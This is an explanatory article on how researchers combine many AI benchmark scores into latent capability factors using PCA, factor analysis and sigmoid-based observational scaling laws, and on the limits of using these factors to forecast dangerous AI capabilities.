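# Latent capability factors from many benchmarks, and their use in forecasting dangerous AI capabilities

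## Why forecasters combine many benchmarks into one capability measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers publish scores on many benchmarks when they release a model, and the scores tend to move together. A model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at programming and general knowledge too. A single number estimated from many benchmarks can therefore account for most of the difference between a strong model and a weak one. Researchers call such a number a latent capability factor, "latent" because no test measures it directly. Forecasters use these factors to predict how future models will do on particular tasks, including those relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

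Some of the demand for such forecasts comes from regulation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its *Safety & Security Chapter* agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions and uncertainties, but they can choose their own method.

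Benchmark scores do not follow a straight line over time. This limits the obvious way to forecast a dangerous skill, which is to plot successive models' scores on a benchmark for that skill against their release dates and extend the line.

### The S-curve

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, divides the range of any benchmark into three regimes. In the lowest, models are far too weak for the benchmark, and all of them score zero or whatever guessing would earn. In the middle regime, scores rise with capability. In the highest, every model scores close to 100%. Pass rates distinguish between models only in the middle regime, and models improve so quickly that they spend little time there.

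Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give examples of benchmarks that are too hard or too easy to distinguish between two models. OpenAI's early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both score very highly on WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

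The usual mathematical description of this shape is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number x, however large or small, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Its inverse is the logit, which turns a score p back into an unbounded number:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds of success. A score of 50% gives odds of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the middle of the curve is at x = 0.

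| x (the logit) | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | |
| −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 points |
| −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 points |
| −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 points |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 points |

Suppose that x goes up by one with each new generation of models. A forecaster who fits a straight line to the first three generations' scores (1.8%, 4.7%, 11.9%) will expect about 26% from the sixth, which actually scores 73%. A later forecaster who fits a line to the three scores from 26.9% to 73.1% will expect 119% two generations later. If both had converted the scores to logits, they would have seen the same increase of one logit per generation.

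The logit can't add information that the benchmark lacks. A score of exactly 0% has no finite logit, and luck has a large effect on scores near the floor. On a 100-question test, one more right answer raises the logit by 0.70 when the score goes from 1% to 2%, but by 0.04 when it goes from 50% to 51%. The simple formula also assumes that scores run from 0 to 100%, but random guessing scores 25% on average on four-option questions, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

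Ho and colleagues assume that benchmark scores follow an S-curve, or sigmoid, as capability rises, because it is the simplest reasonable assumption. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared an S-curve with an adjustable ceiling, a lopsided S-curve and a straight line, fitting each to the best score achieved by each date on five benchmarks. The ordinary S-curve fit best on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a ceiling of 94%, and on the science test GPQA Diamond, with a ceiling of 92%. The straight line did better on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Each benchmark had only seven to ten data points, and several of the comparisons were close. The curves were also fitted against time, and a score follows a sigmoid over time only if capability rises steadily. The sigmoid is still a sensible default, and it is much more plausible than a straight line near the floor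 and the ceiling, where forecasts of dangerous capabilities often have to start.

### From one pass rate to a table of scores

If each benchmark works only over a limited range, the natural remedy is to use several of different difficulty. The raw material is then a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Here is an invented one, with the models in order of release:

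| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| Model B | 88% | 37% | 2% |
| Model C | 98% | 73% | 12% |
| Model D | 100% | 95% | 50% |

The easy benchmark separates A from B but barely separates C from D, and the hard one does the reverse. The three columns are consistent with each other, and together they show that each model is a good deal better than the last. One number per model, called the capability factor, is enough to express this, for example −3, −1, 1 and 3. All but one of the scores in the table are the sigmoid of the model's capability factor minus the benchmark's difficulty, which is −3, 0 or 3.

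The exception is Model B on the medium benchmark, where the rule gives 27% but the table has 37%. This 10-point difference is a residual, the part of a model's score that the factor does not predict. A residual may be noise or reflect a real speciality. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, than their fitted scale predicted, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests image understanding as well as text, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. They consider this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. For anyone worried about one specific dangerous skill, the residuals are at least as important as the factor.

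A benchmark's loading is how strongly its scores reflect the factor. All three benchmarks in the table have strong loadings. A fourth benchmark on which the models scored 40%, 35%, 42% and 38% would have a loading near zero, and a model's position on the factor would not help predict its score on it. If nearly all benchmarks load positively on the same factor, researchers call it a general factor.

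The easy benchmark also illustrates saturation, which occurs when models score so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common saturation is among 60 text benchmarks. It uses the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark, divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those 29.

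The count depends on a debatable choice. To stop very large tests from dominating, the index treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n, which inflates the noise. For a 400-question test on which the top five models score between 86% and 90%, the index is 0.86 if the test counts as 20 questions and 0.05 if it counts as 400. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. The index is also high when the leading models cluster at a low score, which is closer to stalled progress than to saturation. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough figure. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

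Real score matrices are also mostly empty. Krakauer's matrix covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, with 42% of the cells filled. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, under a fifth of the possible total, even after dropping every model with three scores or fewer. Old models came out before new benchmarks existed, and few people run saturated benchmarks on new models. Two models released years apart may share no benchmark, so forecasters can compare them only through the models and benchmarks that connect them.

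### Why not use training compute?

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is an older candidate for a common axis for comparing models. For standard transformer models, it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations.

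Within a family of models, meaning one recipe at several sizes, compute works well. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that general capability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute in each family they examined, with R² above 0.9 (an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit). But each family had a line of its own:

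capability ≈ θ × log(compute) + ν

Here θ and ν differ between model families because some training recipes turn compute into ability more efficiently than others, so models trained with equal compute can differ in capability. A forecaster can avoid this problem by using only one family, but that leaves perhaps three to five models to fit a curve to.

Newer models strain the link further. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than the earlier GPT-4.5, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, because OpenAI had shifted its effort to post-training, the further training that follows the main run. Yet Ho and colleagues put GPT-5 at 2.65 on their capability scale and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, with the original GPT-4 at 1.60. On a compute axis GPT-5 would be a step backwards. (The 2.65 is for GPT-5 at its high reasoning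 setting, so some of the gap may come from computation at the moment of answering, which training compute leaves out entirely.)

Compute figures are often unavailable. Ruan and colleagues point out that there is no public compute information for proprietary models such as GPT-4, but anyone with access to such a model can measure its benchmark scores. This was one reason they developed observational scaling laws, which predict a task score from capability factors instead of compute. These laws predict more accurately than ones based on compute or parameter counts, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

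Regulators have met the same difficulty. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the Act's code of practice considered this threshold reasonable when only a handful of models exceeded it. They warned that it might soon fail to single out the most advanced models, since estimates suggested that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. The remedies they listed included thresholds that take account of capability.

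Compute still has one advantage, which is that a developer knows the compute budget before training begins but can get benchmark scores only once there is a model to test.

### Spearman's general factor

The idea of reducing many test scores to one number comes from psychology. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Charles Spearman (1904) compared how boys at a preparatory school ranked in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and the ability to tell two musical tones apart. Every pair of rankings correlated positively, from 0.40 for music and tone discrimination to 0.83 for classics and French. Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)" and that each also involves something specific to it. He left open what the shared function was. The samples were small, and one of the main correlations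 was based on 22 boys.

The correlations in Spearman's table are all positive, and their sizes also follow a pattern. If the tests shared only one factor, the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their loadings on it, and the ratio between corresponding entries in any two rows would be constant. The rows for classics and French come fairly close to this, with ratios between 1.02 and 1.16 across the other four subjects.

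When scores on different tests are all positively correlated, one number will summarise them reasonably well. In human intelligence tests, the general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance (*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*). But the scores need not come from a single ability inside the test-taker, because positive correlations will support a model with a general factor whether or not such a factor exists (van Bork and colleagues, quoted in *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy*). Psychologists have at least two other explanations for the correlations. Every pair of tests may draw on some of the same basic processes, as in the sampling model described in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*. Or separate abilities may strengthen one another as they develop, for instance when a growing vocabulary helps with abstract reasoning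 (*Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*).

AI models that score well on one benchmark also tend to score well on others. Krakauer compared eight benchmarks and found that all 28 pairs were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. A forecaster can use this pattern without knowing its cause, as long as the pattern lasts. The cause matters when the forecast is about a skill the benchmarks did not cover, or about models built in a new way.

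### The three steps of a forecast

The forecaster first extracts the factor by reducing the score matrix to one or a few numbers per model. They then fit a sigmoid relating the factor to scores on the task of interest, which amounts to fitting a straight line to the logits of those scores. Finally, they extrapolate the factor to a future date and use the sigmoid to predict the task score.

The invented table shows how this can improve a forecast. Suppose that Model D does not exist yet and that the hard benchmark measures a dangerous capability. A straight line through the last two scores on that benchmark, 2% and 12%, gives 22% for the next model. The factor, which is estimated largely from the easy and medium benchmarks, has risen from −3 to −1 to 1, so its next value should be about 3. A line through the logits of 2% and 12%, extended to a factor of 3, gives 48%, and Model D scores 50%.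 The invented numbers were designed to follow the sigmoid, but with real models each of the three steps can go wrong separately.

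## How capability factors are extracted from a table of benchmark scores

To extract a general factor from a score matrix, most researchers use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores on which models differ most. The first sum, PC-1, is the usual estimate of the general factor. PCA uses only the scores, without any information about what the benchmarks test, who built the models or how much compute went into them.

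### PCA step by step

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compares safety benchmarks against a measure of general capability. To build that measure, Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

Once the table has no gaps, the next step is to put its columns on a common scale. For each benchmark, the analyst subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around that average:

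z = (score − average) / standard deviation

Every column then has an average of 0 and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1. Without this step, the benchmarks with the widest spread of percentages would dominate the result.

PCA then finds one weight for each of the p benchmarks. A model's PC-1 score is the weighted sum of its scaled scores:

PC-1 = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₚzₚ

The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise doubling all the weights would increase the variance of the sum. Among the weights that meet this condition, PCA picks the ones that give PC-1 the largest variance and so spread the models out most. These weights are the first eigenvector of the correlation matrix (the table of correlations between every pair of benchmarks), and the variance of PC-1 is the corresponding eigenvalue.

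In the invented table of Models A to D, the average scores are 84% on the easy benchmark, 52.5% on the medium one and 16% on the hard one.

| | Easy (z) | Medium (z) | Hard (z) | PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 | |
| Model A | −1.69 | −1.38 | −0.79 | −2.24 |
| Model B | 0.20 | −0.45 | −0.69 | −0.55 |
| Model C | 0.69 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.65 |
| Model D | 0.79 | 1.24 | 1.69 | 2.14 |

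PC-1 has a variance of 2.58. The three scaled columns have a variance of 1 each, so the total is 3, and PC-1 explains 2.58/3, or 86%, of the variance.

PC-1 ranks the models correctly but distorts the distances between them. The underlying capability factor rises by 2 from each model to the next, while PC-1 rises by 1.7, then 1.2, then 1.5. This happens because PCA adds up percentage scores, which follow an S-curve as capability rises.

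PC-1 scores are also relative to the sample. Zero is the average of the models in the table, and adding or removing models changes every model's score. In Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 models, the listed scores run from −7.56 for a Qwen chat model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, and neither number is meaningful outside that sample.

PCA can extract further components. PC-2 is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with PC-1, and so on. Ruan and colleagues kept three components from eight benchmarks. PC-1 was a weighted average of all eight, PC-2 emphasised mathematics and programming, and PC-3 mainly reflected programming.

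### What determines the share of variance

The share that PC-1 explains follows almost directly from how strongly the benchmarks correlate. Suppose that every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r. No benchmark then deserves more weight than another, so all p weights equal 1/√p. The variance of PC-1 works out as 1 + (p − 1)r, and the total variance is p, so

share explained by PC-1 = (1 + (p − 1)r) / p

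Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.675 between their 12 benchmarks. For the share of variance explained by the first principal component, the formula gives (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70.2%. They found 70.8%.

Real correlations are unequal, so applying the formula to their average gives a minimum for the first component's share of the variance. This is because PCA finds the weights that explain the most variance, which must be at least as much as equal weights explain. In four analyses by Krakauer, each using four benchmarks and the models of one period, the reported share was usually close to this minimum. The formula comes within a percentage point of it in three of them. In the fourth, which had only four models, the formula gives 57% and the reported share was 64%.

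The formula also shows why PC-1's share of the variance is hard to interpret without knowing the number of benchmarks. If r is 0.5, PC-1 explains 75% of the variance with two benchmarks, 60% with five and 51% with forty. Even if the benchmarks are unrelated, PC-1's share is 1/p, which is 20% for five.

### Factor analysis

PCA summarises all the variation in the table, including luck and errors in individual tests. Factor analysis instead starts from a model of how the scores arise. With a single factor f, the scaled score on benchmark j is

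zⱼ = λⱼf + eⱼ

Here λⱼ is the benchmark's loading, and eⱼ is whatever affects this benchmark alone, such as measurement error or a skill that no other test requires. Each benchmark has its own error variance, equal to 1 − λⱼ², so a noisy benchmark can have a large error term without distorting the factor. The factor has to account only for what the benchmarks share. The model implies that the correlation between any two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, as in Spearman's work.

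Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied this method to 156 models and ten current benchmarks. The loadings ranged from 0.943 for GPQA Diamond down to 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many disciplines. A benchmark's squared loading is the share of its variance that the factor explains. This share averages 75% across the ten benchmarks, but it ranges from 89% for GPQA Diamond to 59% for Humanity's Last Exam. A forecaster interested in one skill therefore needs the loading of a benchmark that tests that skill, rather than the average.

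(Some authors use "loading" for the PCA weight, which is a smaller number. Krakauer reports values of 0.44 to 0.46 for five benchmarks. Multiplying them by the square root of the eigenvalue, 4.50, turns them into correlations with PC-1 of 0.93 to 0.98.)

The two methods give similar answers when there are many strongly correlated benchmarks. If every pair of benchmarks has correlation r, a single factor explains a share r of the variance, and PC-1 explains r + (1 − r)/p, where p is the number of benchmarks. For 12 benchmarks correlated at 0.675, the shares are 67.5% and 70.2%. The difference is benchmark-specific variation that PC-1 includes.

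A bigger difference arises when the analyst allows several factors, because the shared variance can be divided among them in many ways. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) fitted a bifactor model to the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. In a bifactor model, every test loads on a general factor and some tests also load on a narrower one, here for knowledge and reading. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. The average correlation between the tests was 0.73, so by the formula PC-1 would have explained at least 75% of the variance in the same data. Much of the gap comes from variance shared by the knowledge and reading tests, which the bifactor model assigns to the narrower factor.

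In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) concluded that capabilities are "not monolithic". They extracted three factors from the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. Together the factors explained 82% of the variance. The largest explained 33%, but this isn't evidence of a weak general factor, because the factors had been rotated. Rotation is a standard technique that redistributes the explained variance to make each factor easier to interpret, and it breaks up any general factor by design. Without rotation, PC-1 would have explained at least 58% of the variance, since the tasks had an average correlation of 0.56. The three-factor model fit poorly, as the researchers expected with so few models.

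### How many factors are real?

PCA produces as many components as there are benchmarks (provided there are enough models), even from random numbers, so the analyst needs a rule for which to keep. An old rule is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that the component accounts for more variance than the average benchmark does. With few models, this rule keeps too many components, because chance alone produces some correlations.

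Parallel analysis tests whether a component's eigenvalue is larger than chance would produce. The analyst shuffles each column of the score matrix separately. Each benchmark keeps the same scores, but they now belong to random models, so any remaining correlation between benchmarks is accidental. Running PCA on thousands of these shuffled tables shows how large the eigenvalues get by chance. A component counts as real if its eigenvalue exceeds, say, 95% of the shuffled ones.

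Krakauer did this with 10,000 shuffles for 19 models and five benchmarks. The first eigenvalue was 4.50, and the threshold from the shuffled data was 2.06. That threshold means that, with so few models, five unrelated benchmarks would produce a PC-1 with at least 41% of the variance one time in twenty. On six benchmarks and nine models, the second eigenvalue was 1.49. The old rule would have kept it, but it fell below the shuffled threshold of 1.92.

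Parallel analysis gives good evidence that a first factor exists but much weaker evidence that there is no second. The eigenvalues must add up to the number of benchmarks. In the 19-model analysis, the first eigenvalue was 4.50 out of a total of 5, which left only 0.50 for all the others. The threshold for the second was 1.48, so no second factor could have passed, even if it existed. Parallel analysis also indicated one factor in Ilić and Gignac's data, but a one-factor model did not fit well, so they turned to the bifactor model. They cite an estimate that parallel analysis gets the number of factors wrong about a quarter of the time.

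### The share of variance across studies

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half of the variance, the lowest share reported among the PCA studies.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Factor analysis, three rotated factors | 82% together, largest 33% |
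| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests, mostly parts of MMLU | Bifactor model | 65.6% (general factor) |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models | 8 | PCA | Nearly 80%; three components about 97% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models | 12 | PCA | 70.8% |
| Ren and colleagues | 27 base models | The same 12 | PCA | 78.3% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Created in 2023 or later | PCA | About half |
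| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis, one factor | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | PCA | 90% |

The results from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have moved on to models that reason at length before answering and most of the old benchmarks are saturated. Burnell and colleagues studied GPT-3 and its contemporaries, and the base models in the 2024 samples (models without the further training that turns them into chatbots) include Llama 2 and Falcon. The older results are still worth remembering because the pattern persisted. Haznitrama and colleagues used none of the eight benchmarks that Ruan and colleagues used, and still found one dominant factor of about the same size.

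The shares differ partly because the methods do, as the bifactor and rotated results show. Among the PCA results, the share also depends heavily on the range of models sampled. If a sample runs from very weak models to very strong ones, the strong ones score higher on every benchmark, so all the correlations are high. Among models of similar overall ability, particular strengths and weaknesses account for more of the variation. Krakauer tested this by fitting a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only how far each model was above or below the line. Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. Removing the time trend lowered PC-1's share from 90% to 77%. The improvement of models over time therefore explains part of the general factor's 90% share, but not all of it.

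The choice of benchmarks matters as well. Three of the tests that Ilić and Gignac used were collections of MMLU questions on different subjects, and they correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. Including near-duplicates like these raises the general factor's share without making it any more general. Epoch AI had a much more varied set, which included video understanding, operating a computer and building factories in a video game. A share of about half implies an average correlation of no more than about 0.5. PC-1 still looked like a general factor, since the weights that Epoch AI lists are all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. (A much weaker second component had high scores for Claude models.)

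This last result is the most relevant to dangerous capabilities, because the tasks of concern are often unlike ordinary exam questions. A single number is less informative about each task when the set of tasks is broader.

### Filling the gaps

Basic PCA needs a score in every cell of the table. One solution is to drop every model with a missing score, as Krakauer did. That left 19 of 39 models when the analysis used five benchmarks, and only nine when it used six. Dropping models this way also favours those from the middle of the period, which are the most likely to have scores on both old and new benchmarks.

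The alternative is imputation, which means filling each gap with an estimate. Ruan and colleagues used PCA for this. In the usual version of the method, the analyst puts a rough guess in each gap, such as the column average, runs PCA, and replaces the guesses with the values that the leading components imply. The analyst then repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing. Because the final estimates fit the components exactly, a table with many of them will look more one-dimensional than it is. This was a small risk for Ruan and colleagues, since under 1% of their cells were empty. When they tested predictions, they fitted the imputation on the weaker models alone, so that no information about the stronger ones could leak into the forecast.

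Epoch AI's table had far more missing scores, which it filled in using nearest neighbours. It first applied the logit to the scores, so that the difference between 98% and 99% counts for more than the difference between 50% and 51%. For each missing score, it then found the five models with the most similar scores on other benchmarks and averaged their results on the missing one, giving closer matches more weight. Epoch AI required at least eight scores per model. Its published weights cover 18 benchmarks, so a model with only eight scores had estimates for the other ten.

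An average of neighbours' scores can't exceed the highest of them. Suppose nobody had run Model D on the hard benchmark, where its true score is 50%. Its nearest neighbour, Model C, scored 12%, so an estimate based on that neighbour alone would be 12%. Estimates will tend to be too low for new models that beat all their predecessors, which are the models a forecaster cares about most. An old model's estimate for a hard new benchmark will tend to be too high, because it has to come from later models, most of them stronger. Both errors make the differences between models look smaller than they are.

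Imputation can also hide a model's speciality. If a developer has trained a model heavily on biology but nobody has published its score on a biology benchmark, either method will assign it the score of an ordinary model with the same general ability.

### Why PC-1 has a ceiling

PC-1 is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, none of which can exceed 100%. If all the weights are positive, PC-1 reaches its maximum when a model answers every question correctly. PC-1 still has a maximum after the columns are scaled, though its value changes.

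In the invented example, a perfect model would have a PC-1 score of 3.58. The table below adds three future models, E, F and G, each with a capability factor 2 higher than the model before it. The weights, averages and standard deviations are still those of the original four models.

| | Capability factor | Score on hard benchmark | PC-1 | Gain in PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 1 | 12% | 0.65 | |
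| Model D | 3 | 50% | 2.14 | 1.5 |
| Model E | 5 | 88% | 3.24 | 1.1 |
| Model F | 7 | 98% | 3.53 | 0.3 |
| Model G | 9 | 99.8% | 3.57 | 0.04 |

Capability keeps rising as fast as before, but PC-1 almost stops. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that AI progress had stalled. PC-1 stays useful for longer than any single easy benchmark because scores on the harder benchmarks keep rising after the easy ones have saturated, but it stops rising once the hardest benchmark saturates.

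The same limit applies to Ruan and colleagues' method, whose capability measures are weighted sums of benchmark scores. The linear relationship they found between PC-1 and the logarithm of compute can continue only while models score below the benchmarks' maximum. A forecaster who extends the line far enough will predict a PC-1 score that no model could achieve.

Refitting PCA on recent models alone doesn't solve the problem. If all of them score between 95% and 97% on a benchmark, dividing by the tiny standard deviation makes that two-point spread count as much as a 60-point spread on another benchmark. Most of the two-point spread may be due to luck and errors in the answer key. Taking logits of the scores before running PCA removes the ceiling, but it makes PC-1 very sensitive to a handful of questions when scores are close to 100%.

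In practice, researchers add harder benchmarks so that PC-1 can still distinguish between the strongest models. This creates a new scale with different weights and a different zero, so a score of 2 on the new PC-1 is not the same level of capability as a score of 2 on the old one. To measure a trend across several years, a forecaster has to score all the models again on a common set of benchmarks or find another way to link the two scales.

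## How a sigmoid links the factors to a single task

An observational scaling law uses a sigmoid to convert a model's position on one or more capability factors into a score on the task of interest. Ruan and colleagues published the fitted coefficients for their main tasks and most of the benchmark scores used to fit them, so anyone can work through the calculations for those tasks using real models.

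### The three equations

The first equation connects the factors to ordinary benchmarks:

benchmark score ≈ γ · S

Here S is the list of a model's factor scores (its first three principal components), and γ is the list of a benchmark's weights on them. The dot means multiplying each factor score by its weight and adding the results. PCA supplies the weights, so we can calculate S directly from benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues subtract each benchmark's average before running PCA but don't divide by the standard deviation, so benchmarks with a wider spread of scores have more influence.

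The second equation is the straight-line relationship between capability and compute within a family of models, now with one line per factor:

S ≈ θ × log(compute) + ν

The third equation predicts the task:

E ≈ h × sigmoid(β · S + α)

E is the model's error rate on the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. β contains one weight per factor, and α shifts the whole curve left or right. The role of h is easier to see in terms of accuracy, which is 1 − E. After reversing the signs of β and α, the equation becomes

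accuracy ≈ (1 − h) + h × sigmoid(β · S + α)

The weakest models then score 1 − h, which is 3% when h is 0.97. Ruan and colleagues allow h to vary between 0.8 and 1, and in most of their fits it was 1.

θ and ν differ between families, but β, α and h do not. This is the law's central assumption. A Llama model and a Qwen model with the same factor scores should do equally well on the task, even if one developer used ten times as much compute as the other. If the assumption holds, a forecaster can fit one curve to dozens of models from different companies.

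The fitting goes as follows:

1. Fill any gaps in the score matrix and run PCA, using only the models reserved for fitting.
2. Rescale the task scores to run from 0 to 1.
3. Search for the β, α and h that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual task scores.

With three factors, the last step has to estimate only five numbers.

The first equation treats benchmark scores as linear functions of the factors, while the third treats task scores as S-curves. Since a task is just another benchmark, the two equations are hard to reconcile over a wide range. The factors also have a maximum, which limits the predictions. With the published coefficients, a model with perfect scores on all eight benchmarks would have a predicted score of 91% on a set of questions in Persian. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the highest possible prediction for models that answer without writing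 out their reasoning is 74%.

### An example with one factor

Suppose that there is a single factor s, and that a task has a score of 10% for models at s = 0 and 25% for models at s = 1. The odds of success are 1/9 and 1/3. The odds have tripled, so the logit has risen by ln 3, or about 1.10. If the logit keeps rising at this rate, the odds triple with every further step:

| s | Odds | Sigmoid | Straight line through the first two scores |
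|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/9 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 55% |
| 4 | 9 | 90% | 70% |

In the notation above, β is ln 3, α is −ln 9 and h is 1.

### Capability in units of Llama 2 compute

The number inside the sigmoid, β · S + α, ranks models by how well they should do on the task, but it has no natural unit. Ruan and colleagues convert it to the compute Meta would have needed to build an equally good Llama 2 model. They fit a straight line between this number and the logarithm of compute for the Llama 2 family, then use that line to estimate the equivalent compute for every other model from its number.

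For GSM8K with written-out reasoning, the line is

β · S + α = 2.04 × log₁₀(C) − 5.53

where C is compute in units of 10²¹ operations. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, has benchmark scores that put the left-hand side at 0.42. This corresponds to a predicted score of 60% and a C of about 820, or 8.2 × 10²³ operations. The real figure is 8.4 × 10²³, and the two should be close because Llama 2 defines the scale.

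Microsoft's phi-2 has only 2.7 billion parameters, and its training took about 2.3 × 10²² operations. Its benchmark scores give a sigmoid input of 0.81, which corresponds to a predicted score of 69%. Its Llama-2-equivalent compute is 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 50 times what Microsoft used. Ruan and colleagues think the Phi models look so efficient partly because other models generated some of their training data, and the training compute estimate leaves out the compute used to generate it.

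Each task has its own β, so a model can have a different equivalent compute for every task. Phi-2's equivalent compute for multiplying two-digit numbers is 2.7 × 10²³, about a fifth of its figure for GSM8K. Equivalent compute is therefore a convenient unit for charting a single task, but it isn't a general measure of how advanced a model is.

### Trouble near the floor

Suppose the true score in the example above is 1% at s = 0 instead of 10%, and the odds still triple with each step. The true scores are then 1%, 2.9%, 8.3%, 21% and 45%, and the forecaster has seen only the first two.

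On a 100-question test, one lucky answer can raise the 1% score to 2%. The line through the two logits then becomes much flatter, and the forecast for s = 4 drops from 45% to 9%. If the second score is a point too high instead, the forecast rises to 73%. In the original example, the same one-point errors would only move the forecast from 90% to 87% or 92%.

Extrapolation magnifies the error. With scores at s = 0 and s = 1, the predicted logit at s = 4 is four times the logit at s = 1 minus three times the logit at s = 0. The lucky answer raises the logit at s = 0 by 0.70, so it lowers the predicted logit by 2.1.

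To reduce the problem, Ruan and colleagues fit the curve to the scores instead of the logits, so a score of exactly zero causes no difficulty. They also use dozens of models, so random errors in the scores partly cancel out. But curves with very different slopes look almost the same near zero, and adding more models that score 1% does little to distinguish them. They warn that the confidence intervals may be wide on the Persian questions, where few of the weaker models did better than guessing. When they extended the method to newer benchmarks, they picked ones on which at least some open models already had non-trivial scores, which ruled out two candidates.

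If no existing model can do a dangerous task at all, the forecaster has no successes to fit a sigmoid to. They need either an easier version of the task or a scoring rule that gives credit for partial progress.

### Backtests on "emergent" tasks

The main tests used tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. Earlier researchers had called some of these tasks emergent because scores stayed near chance as models grew, then rose sharply. Ruan and colleagues suspected that the apparent jumps came from testing too few models. With five models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute, even a smooth S-curve can look like a sudden jump.

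The four tasks were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. The standard split used 47 models for fitting, all trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model (8.4 × 10²² operations), and 30 stronger models for testing.

Many of the 47 models already scored near 100% on the two arithmetic tasks, so Ruan and colleagues split the models differently for those tasks, lowering the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value. They also removed GSM8K from the benchmarks used to derive the factors, because a maths test that includes arithmetic would have made the prediction too easy.

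The table shows the root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical size of a prediction error, on the held-out models. An RMSE of 0.10 corresponds to ten percentage points. The last two rows are for GSM8K with prompting methods explained below.

| Task | Training compute | PC-1 alone | Three components | Four components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Persian questions | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
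| Three-digit subtraction | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
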